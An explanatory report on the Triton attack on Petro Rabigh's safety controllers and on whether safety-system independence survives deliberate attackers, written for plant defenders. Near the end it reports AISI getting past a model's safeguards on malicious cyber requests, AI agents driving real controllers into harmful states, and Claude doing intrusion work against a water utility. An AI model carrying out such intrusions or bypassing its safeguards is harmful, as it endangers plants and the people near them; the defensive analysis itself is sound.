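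After realising they had been discovered, the intruders deleted their tools from the engineering workstations in mid-August. When the plant's security staff changed passwords and added login codes sent by text message, the intruders altered phone numbers in the company's contact lists to capture the codes. They also broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

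Dragos obtained the malware in mid-November and warned its customers and the US government. The public learned of it on 14 December 2017, when FireEye published an analysis that did not name the plant.

### Why the plant tripped

According to Idaho National Laboratory, investigators found that the application code in the redundant processors had failed a validation check, and that the controllers had then gone to their safe state. The FBI also reports that several controllers detected an anomaly, which it attributes to bugs in the malware. It is therefore well established that an internal fault in the safety controllers, not a dangerous pressure or temperature, caused the plant to shut down.

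The link between the bugs and the failed check is less certain. Idaho National Laboratory took its description of the check from other public reports, and neither the laboratory nor the FBI identifies which bug was responsible. CISA's tests offer some support for the link, because at least one main processor faulted when the agency repeated one of the malware's steps.

If only one processor had disagreed with the other two, the controller's voting scheme should have removed it and kept the plant running. The full trip suggests that at least two processors were affected, or that any failure of this check stops the controller. Either explanation fits the published accounts.

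Nothing in the public accounts of the August shutdown suggests that the process was close to a hazardous limit, so E&E News is misleading when it describes the shutdown as a "last-gasp effort to prevent a gas release and deadly explosion". If the malware had worked as intended, the plant would probably have kept running normally that evening, but the intruders would have been able to disable its safety functions. An explosion would have required a separate upset, accidental or deliberate.

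The controllers' fail-safe design did reveal the malware. Their designers had programmed them to stop the plant if a check showed that their own processors might be unreliable, and the check worked even though the cause was an attack rather than a failing component. But detection depended on the intruders making a mistake. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, the first version of the government's analysis, warned readers not to assume that the malware still had its bugs or that no working copy existed.

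### How the intruders could reach a separate safety system

Petro Rabigh had dedicated safety controllers and a dedicated workstation to program them, so its safety equipment was separate in the ordinary sense. However, several conditions together allowed the attackers to reach it.

In recommendations that Dragos reproduces, Schneider Electric advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks and never to connect the programming workstation to any other network. It also advises them to keep controllers in locked cabinets, never to leave them in program mode, and to show an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller's key is turned to that mode. Dragos gives no date for the recommendations but writes that following them would have protected the older controllers at the attacked plant.

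| Condition | What it made possible | Did it go against advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly configured firewall facing the internet | Entry into the business network | Yes, against ordinary security practice |
| Poorly configured buffer network, and remote access with stolen passwords | Entry into the plant network | Yes, against ordinary security practice |
| Safety workstation reachable from other networks | Remote use of the computer that programs the safety controllers | Yes, against Schneider Electric's recommendations |
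| Key switches left in the program position | Loading of the malware into the controllers | Yes, against Schneider Electric's recommendations |
| Program-mode alarms that staff had to acknowledge only once a day | Loading without anyone investigating | Partly: the alarm existed, but the procedure made it ineffective |
| No authentication when programming the controllers | Programming by any computer with access, unless the plant restricted it | No, this was a property of the older product |
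| An unknown flaw in the firmware | Alterations that worked in any key position | No, the plant could not have known about it |

The intruders used a workstation that was connected to the control system but not shared between control and safety. This matters to a plant checking its own separation, because a dedicated workstation doesn't isolate the SIS if people can open a remote session on that workstation from elsewhere. The intruders' use of the workstation also made some of the controllers' security settings less useful. A plant could restrict which computers were allowed to program a controller, but CISA points out that an attacker could use the approved workstation.

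Idaho National Laboratory writes at one point that the intruders turned the physical key to program mode on 4 August. This is hard to reconcile with a remote attack, unless someone on site helped them. Dragos reports that the key was in program mode during operation, and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only controllers left in that mode. The simplest explanation is that staff had left the keys in program mode after earlier work.

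Alarms gave operators a last chance to stop the attack. While the intruders were loading the malware, operators saw alarms that the controllers were in program mode but dismissed them because the plant's procedures required only one acknowledgement a day. If staff had left the keys in the program position for a long time, the same alarm would have appeared every day without consequence, and operators would have had little reason to react to it.

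According to Dragos, many companies put their safety and control systems on one network, partly to save wiring and support costs. LOGIIC, an oil and gas industry group, had studied the security implications several years earlier. Connecting the two systems did not by itself violate IEC 61511, but a security risk assessment under the 2016 edition should have identified this route if it covered remote access to the safety workstation.

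### The disagreement over a product flaw

According to Schneider Electric and the US government, the malware exploited a flaw in the controller. The company described the flaw, which was previously unknown, at a conference in 2018. CISA reports that it affected firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4, and according to the FBI, Schneider Electric fixed it in version 11.3, released in June 2018. Dragos had written in December 2017 that the malware used "no real vulnerability or exploit" and depended instead on knowledge of the controllers and the process.

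The later accounts are more reliable on this point. CISA tested the malware and worked with the manufacturer, while Dragos said it had not received two of the program files that the intruders loaded into the controllers.

Dragos was right, however, that the intruders didn't need a flaw to load a program into a controller. The controller would accept a program when its key was in the program position. They needed the flaw to get from an ordinary program to the protected firmware. Updating the firmware would therefore have blocked this version of the malware, but an intruder at the safety workstation could still have loaded altered trip logic while the key was in that position.

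### Damage, or preparation for damage

The malware could do more than stop the plant, but it isn't known whether the intruders had decided to cause physical damage. In its first assessment, quoted in Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia*, FireEye concluded with "moderate confidence" that the intruders were developing the capability to cause such damage and had shut the plant down by accident. E&E News' sources also believed that the intruders wanted to keep their access and wait for the right moment.

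The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the conspirators designed the malware to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to operate normally. The charges include attempting to damage an energy facility.

Dragos originally thought the attackers more likely wanted to shut the plant down than to damage it. To cause damage, an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the process and would have to find a hazard with no remaining physical safeguard. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn enough through network espionage alone. A shutdown takes much less knowledge, since any unexplained change in a safety system may lead operators to stop the plant while they investigate.

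An analyst at SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, argued instead that the effort spent on the safety controllers makes more sense if the intruders wanted to prevent a trip. The analyst reasoned that intruders who only wanted to stop production could have done so more easily through the control system, which is more accessible and offers more ways to do it.

The intruders' behaviour fits the second explanation better. They had caused a shutdown in June but continued working on the malware for two months. After the August trip, they deleted their tools and tried to keep their access. This does not prove that they planned to cause an explosion at Petro Rabigh. They may have wanted the ability to cause one in a future conflict, or used the plant to develop a tool for another target.

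### Whether a second tool existed for the control system

Some analysts expected to find a matching tool that would drive the process into danger. The SANS analyst asked where this "twin" was and suggested that investigators might not have looked beyond the SIS. CISA thought it "very likely" that someone had developed such a component but acknowledged that none had been found.

One file in the malware contains functions that Triton did not need, which suggested to CISA that the programmers had written the file for other industrial equipment or for an unknown project. CISA said the file might have come from a second tool aimed at control systems, but it had no hard evidence for this.

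There is better evidence that the intruders had access to the control system. Idaho National Laboratory reports that they used one of the control system's engineering workstations. In a later statement quoted by SC Media, the US Treasury said that the intruders had also tried to disrupt the plant's distributed control systems, but it did not identify any malware made for that purpose.

The intruders may not have needed a second tool to cause damage. From a control system workstation, they could potentially have changed set points with the plant's own software. They could also have disabled the safety functions and waited for an accidental upset, a possibility the SANS analyst also raises. The lack of a known second tool is therefore poor evidence that they never intended to cause damage.

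### Who was responsible

Suspicion first fell on Iran, a rival of Saudi Arabia, and investigators did find signs that a group linked to Iran had probed Petro Rabigh's networks. But in October 2018, after investigating Triton, FireEye reported with "high confidence" that the activity was linked to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM) in Moscow.

FireEye based this partly on an internet address registered to the institute and an online nickname found in one of the group's tools. It acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built Triton. It also could not rule out that employees had acted without permission, though it considered this less plausible. The institute did not respond to E&E News.

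On 23 October 2020, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute, which it called "connected to the destructive Triton malware" (RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020)). A federal grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and the Justice Department unsealed the indictment on 24 March 2022. He faces two charges with maximum sentences of 20 years each and one with a maximum of five. He is presumed innocent unless a court convicts him. The Treasury later sanctioned Gladkikh, the institute's director and a deputy director.

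The US government's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (CISA, FBI and DOE, 2022) unambiguously describes the intruders as Russian cyber actors with ties to the institute. The motive is less clear. Dmitriy Frolovskiy, a political analyst in Moscow, told E&E News that an attack ordered by the Kremlin would be strange given Russia's good relations with Saudi Arabia at the time. Others thought the plant might have been a convenient place to practise.

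### Later activity

According to the indictment, the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States between February and July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to enter the computer systems of the company that owned them. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that FireEye later found the Triton group at a second critical infrastructure facility and thought there was a good chance that it was in other networks too. Intruders in a facility's network may not have reached its safety controllers, which took weeks of work at Petro Rabigh.

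In March 2022, the FBI warned that the group was still targeting the energy sector and that older, vulnerable Triconex controllers remained in use. It also warned that attackers could design similar malware for other manufacturers' safety systems. In a joint notice, CISA, the FBI and the Energy Department said they had no information at that time that the group had intentionally disrupted any American energy infrastructure. Neither notice names a second plant where attackers had reached safety controllers.

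It is uncertain whether that has happened between then and October 2026. A lack of publicly known cases would be only limited reassurance, because companies may keep an attack secret or fail to recognise it. If the August trip had not prompted a wider search, Petro Rabigh might still attribute the June trip to a mechanical fault.

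## Whether independence holds against a deliberate attacker

At Petro Rabigh, the same intruders reached both the control system and the safety controllers. The usual case for relying on an SIS depends on these two layers failing independently, so that both are lost together only by chance.

### The argument from multiplied probabilities

That case has two premises:

1. The process does harm only if the control system loses control and the trip also fails.
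2. The trip is no more likely to fail when control has failed than at any other time.

If both are true, an analyst can multiply the controller's failure rate by the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD). For the example vessel without its relief valve, a controller failure every ten years and a trip PFD of 0.005 give an overpressure about once in 2,000 years.

This argument doesn't depend on why the controller failed, so it appears to cover attacks as well. *Secure the SIS*, a trade article in Control Global, treats an attack on the BPCS as equivalent to a normal equipment failure or human error, which the SIS stops in the usual way. The article adds that the SIS must itself withstand attack, and meeting that condition is most of the difficulty.

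The first premise largely holds for attacks too. Disabling the vessel's trip harms nobody as long as the pressure stays normal. The exceptions are processes where the SIS can cause harm by itself, for example by operating valves in the wrong order.

The evidence for the second premise comes almost entirely from accidental failures. Engineers derive failure rates from the maintenance records and proof tests of equipment that wore out, clogged or drifted. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, accept that physical failures of the BPCS and the SIS are close to independent, because plants usually give the two systems separate sensors, processors, valves and power supplies. They argue that the premise no longer holds once attacks count as failures.

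An attacker has a reason to cause both failures together. Someone who can reach both layers would disable the trip first and then raise the pressure. The chance that the trip fails, given that the controller has failed, then rises from 0.005 towards 1, even though the hardware is as reliable as before. Neither a recent proof test nor a higher SIL prevents this, since a SIL's failure target doesn't account for sabotage.

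The table compares the vessel's trip with a SIL 3 trip whose hardware fails one-tenth as often. The left column gives the share of controller failures that are attacks on both layers.

| Share of controller failures that are attacks on both layers | Chance that the SIL 2 trip fails when needed | Chance that the SIL 3 trip fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
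| 1% | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Nobody knows this share for any real plant, and it may be tiny. But at 1% the better trip is hardly worth its price, and at 10% the two trips are practically the same.

Disabling the trip is dangerous even if the attacker never causes an upset. If an intruder disables it and nobody notices for six months, there is about a 5% chance that the controller will fail by accident in that time with no working trip behind it. With a working trip, the chance of an unprotected failure over the same period is 0.025%.

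### Adding attacks to the calculation

Tantawy and colleagues keep layer of protection analysis (LOPA) and add attacks to it. They start from the data link that many plants install between the BPCS and the SIS. An attacker can go for the SIS directly, or take over the BPCS first and use the link to reach the SIS. Let c be the probability that an attacker takes over the BPCS, s the probability of a successful direct attack on the SIS, and m the probability of moving from the BPCS to the SIS. Ignoring attacks in the opposite direction, their formula for losing both systems becomes

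P(both) = c × (s + m − s × m)

Suppose, using invented figures, that c is 0.1, s is 0.01 and m is 0.5. The attacker's probability of compromising both systems is 0.001 without the link and about 0.05 with it, or about fifty times as high. Tantawy and colleagues note that when the SIS is well protected against direct attack, the route through the BPCS may be easier, because the SIS treats the BPCS as a trusted device.

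Their method also shows that attacks and hardware faults count toward the same limit. For the example vessel, with its relief valve, the trip may fail in at most 1% of controller failures if the company is to meet its target. If 0.5% of controller failures are attacks that also disable the trip, the hardware may have a PFD of at most about 0.005, which the trip just achieves with yearly tests. If 1% of controller failures are such attacks, they reach the limit on their own and no trip is reliable enough.

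According to Tantawy and colleagues, security failures of the two systems become independent again if the link doesn't exist or is fully secure. This follows from the formula, because m is then zero. But the formula also assumes that direct attacks on the two systems succeed or fail independently, which is hard to believe when the same people carry out both. Removing the link closes one route, often the easiest, but a single stolen password, contractor's laptop or disloyal employee may still give attackers access to both systems.

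The method's inputs are a further weakness. It takes its attack probabilities from attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes into a system, and from penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. A penetration test shows whether one team could get in with the time and tools it had, but gives little idea of how often a determined group will try or how that group will respond to the defences it finds.

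### Two jobs for the attacker

Separation could still help a great deal if it forces the attacker to develop a separate attack for each system. The control system and the SIS may come from different suppliers, with different engineering software and different weaknesses. The Triton intruders spent months in the plant's networks, and their first two known attempts on the safety controllers each ended in a shutdown.

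This is a good reason to keep the systems apart, but it doesn't justify multiplying the probabilities of compromising each one. Much of the work of attacking one also helps in attacking the other. Once intruders have passed the outer firewall, collected passwords and learned how the plant's staff work, they only need to do the work specific to the SIS. They may not even have to work out which upset is dangerous, because the plant's hazard study lists the initiating events, the harm each can cause and the layers of protection against it, and staff often keep that study on the business network.

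Attackers can also repeat their attempts. When an accidental fault causes a demand, the trip either works or fails on that one occasion. But if each attempt to disable the trip has a 10% chance of success, an intruder who goes unnoticed for 20 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Detection reduces an intruder's chance of eventual success far more than a modest increase in difficulty does. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 40% chance of discovery, which ends the campaign. The intruder then succeeds only one time in five, however patient they are. If there were no chance of discovery, halving the chance of success per attempt would only double the time needed on average.

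A separate safety controller can help reveal a clumsy attack because it tends to trip the plant when something goes wrong inside the controller. But the trip reveals the attack only if someone finds the cause, and nobody did after the June trip at Petro Rabigh. A plant that wants to count the extra work of attacking a second system as protection should therefore investigate unexplained trips as possible attacks, and the investigation should include the computers engineers use to program the safety controllers.

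### Zones and security levels

The IEC 62443 series is the main set of standards for the security of industrial control systems. A plant that follows it divides its equipment into zones with common security needs and controls the connections, or conduits, between them. Part 3-2, on risk assessment, requires safety-related equipment to be in zones that are physically or logically separate from those of other equipment. If a plant can't separate safety-related equipment from the rest, it must treat the whole mixed zone as safety-related.

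The plant then sets a target security level for each zone. The levels describe the attacker that the zone should withstand:

| Security level | Threat |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
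| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

ISA TR84.00.09, a technical report from the International Society of Automation, covers security across the safety lifecycle. Engineers who follow it consider the security of a safety function at the same stages as its reliability, from the first assessment through design and testing to maintenance. IEC 61511 cites the report as guidance for the security risk assessment in clause 8.2.4, so a plant can comply with the standard in other ways.

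A supplier might claim that putting an SIS in its own zone, at level 3, makes it independent again. Zones and conduits do address the weaknesses that let the Triton intruders in, such as a safety workstation that other networks could reach. A plant that had applied them properly would have been much harder to attack.

Security levels run from 1 to 4, like SILs, but they aren't probabilities, and there is no accepted way to convert security level 3 into a PFD. The levels also rank attackers by strength, which creates a dependence between zones. Suppose one in ten of the groups that attack a plant can get through the control zone's defences and one in a hundred can get through the safety zone's. A group good enough for the safety zone can probably get through the weaker control zone too, where the defences would mostly just delay it. The realistic figure for getting through both is therefore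 close to one in a hundred, rather than the one in a thousand that multiplying would give.

The achieved level also changes after the assessment. A technician may open a firewall for weekend maintenance and forget to close it, or a newly discovered flaw may weaken every controller of one type at once. Hardware wears out slowly enough for yearly proof tests to give a useful average probability of failure. Security has no comparable test interval, because a new flaw can become known the day after an audit.

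### Leaving attack probabilities out

Some practitioners would drop the probabilities and ask only which safeguards an attacker can reach. Marszal's method, for example, does this by going through the plant's hazard study. This approach has a sound basis. Analysts can estimate how often valves stick because thousands have stuck, but the public record contains hardly any attacks on safety controllers. Attackers also react to the analysis, so if a plant defends the scenarios it considers likely, a well-informed attacker will choose another.

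By this analysis, only the relief valve can be relied on to protect the example vessel against a deliberate attacker. If the process had no relief valve, two layers that an attacker could reach would count as one layer at most, whatever their SILs.

One drawback of the method is that reachability is a matter of degree in practice. A safety controller on an isolated network, with its key in a locked cabinet, is out of reach for most intruders but not for an employee with access to the cabinet. The analyst must either call it reachable and give the plant no credit for its precautions, or call it unreachable and rely on everyone following the rules. Another drawback is that a large site may find hundreds of scenarios with no unreachable safeguard. It then has to rank them by the harm they could do, because the method doesn't use likelihood.

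A plant can reasonably use ordinary LOPA, which multiplies probabilities, to choose a SIL for accidental failures. For attacks, it can go through the same scenarios again with the failure probability of every layer an attacker can reach set to 1. This overstates the risk, which is the safer error, and the result doesn't become outdated as attackers improve. The method of Tantawy and colleagues is most useful for comparing designs, because an analyst can see how much a link or a shared workstation matters without having to trust the absolute figures.

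### Separate and integrated platforms

The dispute over whether one supplier's platform should handle both control and safety is older than learned controllers. The 61508 Association has reservations about integration but gives several arguments for it. In a traditional design, control and safety equipment usually comes from different companies, and the plant's engineers assume that their faults will differ. The supplier of an integrated platform has to address common causes of failure explicitly, typically by using different hardware and software for the two functions, and an outside body certifies the result. Combining both functions in one logic solver can also improve diagnostics, so fewer dangerous failures stay hidden until the next proof test.

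Using one platform for control and safety also has practical advantages. Engineers have only one set of tools to learn, and they don't have to copy tag names and ranges by hand between two databases, which easily introduces mistakes. One platform may also cost less to buy and maintain. Siemens' *Managing Your Risk* argues that physical separation is inefficient and encourages workarounds. Siemens sells control and safety systems, so it has an interest in the question, but the point about workarounds is fair, because somebody will eventually use a memory stick if staff have no approved way to get data out of an isolated safety system.

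The 61508 Association states that cyber risk grows with integration. In an integrated system, where the control and safety logic solvers share a network, safety can still have a separate zone, but the system needs firewalls. If control and safety run in one logic solver, they share a single zone. A shared engineering workstation is awkward because it belongs to both zones. Its access controls guard against inadvertent changes, but they may not stop an intruder who has taken over an authorised engineer's session.

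Arguments for integration mostly concern accidental faults, and arguments against it mostly concern attacks. For a rough comparison using the example vessel, suppose integration improves diagnostics enough to halve the trip's PFD, from 0.005 to 0.0025. That gain disappears if integration also lets an attacker cause one in every 400 controller failures and disable the trip at the same time. An engineer can check the PFD improvement against the supplier's failure data, but can only guess the share of failures that such attacks would cause. One in 400 is small enough to make a cautious owner hesitate.

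A learned controller strengthens the case for separating the SIS from the control system. Its developers need plant data for training and a way to load new versions of the model, so the control system has more connections and more people with access than it would with a conventional controller. A dedicated safety workstation and a one-way data connection out of the SIS would keep this traffic away from the trip function. The control system could still compare safety readings with its own, because that only requires data to flow out of the SIS.

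### How far attackers' skill has moved

The Triton attack took specialists, money and time, so until recently it was reasonable to think that few groups could attack both the control and safety layers of a plant. AI systems that can carry out parts of an attack without guidance may make the skills needed less scarce.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to finish this range in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as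 a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

The model failed because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage. It also reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. A plant therefore can't rely on AI companies' safeguards to block such requests.

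AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with anything from about 7% to 65%. But going from no successes to some took about a month and didn't require a new model.

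AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend. AISI hasn't determined whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The test has few tasks of the greatest length, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so it can no longer measure these models well.

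In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what the company calls the Critical level of cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

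### A test on real industrial controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant public experiment for a plant. It connected four real commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers commonly used to control industrial equipment, to simulated processes such as a heated vessel and a set of linked tanks. AI agents were given network access to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful state to bring about. They had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of its values mattered. Five models made three attempts at each combination of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs.

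| How far the run got | Runs |
|---|---|
| Never obtained a valid reading from the controller | 98 |
| Obtained a reading but didn't change a value that affects the process | 5 |
| Changed such a value but couldn't hold the harmful state | 62 |
| Held the harmful state for the required time | 75 |

The agents succeeded in 31% of runs, and at least once with every pairing of controller and process. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. Unfamiliar communication methods stopped many of the weaker models early, but Zhou and colleagues expect better models to overcome that obstacle.

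Protective logic inside the controller did not prevent every harmful state. In the heating process, a trip forced cooling above 135 °C, but the researchers counted anything over 130 °C as harmful. The agents held the temperature above 130 °C in 20 of the 36 runs in which they changed a relevant value. In another process, the harm came from a high level and a high temperature together, but the recovery logic dealt only with the level. An attacker who understands the trip can aim for a harmful state that it doesn't cover.

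More process data also made the agents more effective. On two of the controllers, Zhou and colleagues let the agents see additional measurements and the state of the control loops. Among runs in which an agent had changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%. Learned controllers depend on this kind of data, so a plant that collects it for them should ensure that access to the data doesn't include permission to change anything.

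These controllers were not an SIS. Their protective logic ran in the same device the agents were attacking, an arrangement IEC 61511 tries to prevent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that independent safety mechanisms shouldn't rely on values an attacker can change through that same interface. Their experiment supports separating protective logic from control but doesn't measure how well separation works.

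A real safety controller would pose problems that neither this experiment nor AISI's results address. Zhou and colleagues barred the agents from managing the controller, so nobody tested whether they could load new logic as the Triton intruders did, or how they would handle a key switch in the run position. The agents could make up to 100 moves per run and learn from their mistakes without penalty. On a live plant, a mistake may trip the process, and operators may intervene. AISI's ranges likewise had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

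That last omission matters because current agents are noisy. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six AI systems on simulated networks that included defences. It reports that the systems completed a fair share of the attack tasks, but their results varied between runs, and they triggered decoys and left warning signals. This is a reason for plants to monitor the safety network closely. Very little legitimate traffic crosses it, so an agent exploring it should stand out.

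In the one documented case of an intruder using AI to look for industrial equipment, someone broke into the business network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder had shown no previous interest in industrial systems. Claude identified one server on its own as a gateway to the plant's control equipment, rated it a valuable target and tried many passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got any further.

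Dragos concludes that current AI models add no new techniques against industrial systems but make those systems easier to find for people already inside a business network. Dragos sells the kind of network monitoring it recommends here, but it plays down the threat as much as it emphasizes it. The case also makes the IEC 62443 levels a less reliable guide to who might attack, because they distinguish general skills from skills specific to control systems, and here an intruder with only general skills could get some of the specific ones from a commercial AI service.

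### Official advice in 2026

The most recent American guidance comes close to abandoning the premise that independence holds against an attacker. CISA published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* on 29 April 2026 with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. The guide applies "zero trust" to industrial plants, which means that an organisation assumes an intruder is already inside and checks every request for access, wherever it comes from. CISA wrote it mainly for US government organisations but invites any plant to use it.

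CISA recommends dividing networks into small segments with strict rules for what may pass between them. One of its examples is the boundary between control systems and safety systems, where segmentation is meant to keep an adversary who has taken over the control system from compromising the SIS. CISA also warns buyers against products that rely on an air gap or on segmentation alone. People can bridge air gaps and misconfigure network boundaries, so CISA wants plants to keep checking that the boundaries still work. CISA's guide follows ISA/IEC 62443, so a plant that already uses that series can build on its existing work. According to Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*, a blog post from a security company, the International Society of Automation had already published a document in August 2024 on achieving zero-trust aims with those standards.

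Several of the guide's recommendations apply directly to a safety workstation. Remote users should enter through a single hardened computer that requires more than a password. Changes to the logic or firmware of critical systems should also require a second proof of identity. CISA notes that physical presence often serves as that proof in existing plants. The key switch on a safety controller works this way, as long as staff don't leave it in the program position.

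CISA doesn't want security to get in the way of safety. It insists on emergency access for operators and advises plants to prioritize verifying the origin of messages between devices over keeping them secret. An expired certificate on an encrypted connection could stop communication altogether, whereas a device can still read an unencrypted message whose signature has expired. CISA also recommends that changes to security rules go through the same formal review as other changes, including a check of their effect on safety systems.

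If a plant detects an intruder on its safety network, CISA suggests shutting down the process as a precaution, which limits the damage to lost production. If the intrusion is on a disconnected engineering workstation, CISA says the owner may reasonably keep running. The advice is sensible because operators can't know whether a compromised SIS will trip when needed. Following it requires a way to stop the process without relying on the safety controllers, such as an emergency stop that cuts power directly to the shut-off valves.

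## What hardwired and mechanical barriers add, and what no trip can prevent

An emergency stop that cuts the power to a shut-off valve works even if an intruder controls every computer in the plant. Engineers can give other safeguards some of this protection. They could run the example vessel's trip on a networked safety controller, lock that controller against remote changes, or build the trip from relays. The vessel's relief valve needs no electronics at all. The less a safeguard depends on a network, the less an attacker can do to it, but the plant's engineers also lose diagnostics and the ability to change it easily.

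### Four kinds of barrier

| Barrier | Remote changes it rules out | What can still defeat it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked programmable safety controller | None completely; passwords and firewalls only make them harder | An intruder at the engineering workstation, a corrupted update from a supplier, software faults, wrong settings | Constant work on security, in return for the best diagnostics and the easiest changes |
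| The same controller with a physical lock on program changes and a one-way data link | Changes to the program and the trip point, while the lock and the link both hold | A key left in the wrong position, an infected laptop during authorised work, a corrupted update, software faults, wrong settings | A visit to the controller for every change, and separate wiring for resets and bypasses |
| Relays or fixed electronics | Any change to the logic or the trip point | Someone at the cabinet, a forgotten bridging wire, faulty parts, wrong settings | Fewer diagnostics, more manual testing, and rewiring for every change |
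| Relief valve or rupture disc | Any change to the device | Blockage, a closed isolation valve, the wrong spring or disc, too small a size | Release of the contents, awkward tests, and usually no sign of its condition in the control room |

While the process is running, a networked controller can compare its transmitters' readings, check its own processors, and move the shut-off valve part of the way to show that it isn't stuck. If monthly partial movements reveal 60% of the hidden failures in the example trip and the yearly test reveals the rest, the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) falls from 0.005 to about 0.0023. Engineers can also correct a badly chosen trip point in minutes, but an intruder who takes over their workstation can change the trip point just as quickly.

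### Blocking changes and sending data one way

A physical switch can block program changes by breaking a circuit that the controller needs to write to its memory, and no software can get around that. In other designs, the firmware reads the switch's position and blocks changes when the switch is set to run. The controllers at Petro Rabigh evidently relied on firmware, because the Triton malware could make changes with the key in any position once it had altered that firmware. A buyer should therefore find out which kind of switch a controller has.

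The strictest one-way link, often called a data diode, has a light source on the SIS side and a light sensor on the other, with nothing to carry a signal back. Operators can see the vessel's pressure but can't send a command through the link, and neither can anyone else. Many plants use software restrictions instead. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance gives read-only access as an example of how the BPCS can display safety data without compromising the trip. That protection lasts only until someone changes the access setting or finds a flaw in the software that enforces it. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mentions a hardware-based one-way device as an acceptable way to deny intruders an electronic path into safety systems.

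With a one-way link, operators can't send resets and bypasses over the network, so the plant needs wired buttons and key switches for these commands. Technicians also have to go to the controller to change its program, and most of the remaining risk comes from these visits. If they unlock the controller for eight hours twice a year, it is open to changes less than 0.2% of the time, but malware already on their laptop can stay inactive until the controller is unlocked. Comparing the loaded program with an approved copy helps if the comparison doesn't rely on the same laptop.

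A locked controller can still act on a false reading. A technician or an intruder who changes the transmitter's range can raise the actual pressure at which the trip acts, as can a wrong range in a shared engineering database. The plant needs to lock the transmitter's settings too, or use a transmitter that nobody can configure remotely.

### Relays and fixed electronics

In a relay version of the trip, rising pressure opens an electrical contact at 100 bar. A relay then loses its current and cuts the supply to the solenoid valve, which lets the shut-off valve close. A mechanical adjustment on the pressure switch sets the trip point, so changing it takes a person with a tool.

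The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance gives a PFD of 0.0077 for a system with a single switch, relay logic and a single final element. Replacing the programmable trip with such a system would reduce reliability very little for a single pressure limit. The example vessel would burst about once in 130,000 years instead of once in 200,000, still within the company's target of once in 100,000.

Relays are less practical for complex logic. Lighting a furnace safely takes a series of timed steps, including blowing out any leftover gas, and a relay cabinet that controls these steps is hard to build, test and alter. A pressure switch also gives no continuous reading, so a seized one appears to work until the next proof test. If a technician bridges a contact during a test and forgets to remove the wire, the circuit will usually give no warning.

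Fixed electronics overcome some of these drawbacks. An analog transmitter sends its reading as a continuous electric current, which a simple circuit can compare with a set value. But some modern modules that do analog jobs contain microprocessors, so a buyer who wants a software-free trip has to check each part.

### Relief valves and rupture discs

A rupture disc is a thin sheet, usually of metal, that bursts at a set pressure and stays open until someone replaces it. A relief valve closes again when the pressure drops. Fluid pressure opens both devices.

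Mechanical barriers can still fail through poor maintenance. Someone may leave the isolation valve below a relief valve closed after maintenance work, or refit the relief valve with a spring for the wrong pressure. Technicians usually have to remove a relief valve to test it properly. They can't test a rupture disc at its bursting pressure without destroying it, so they rely on tests of other discs from the same batch.

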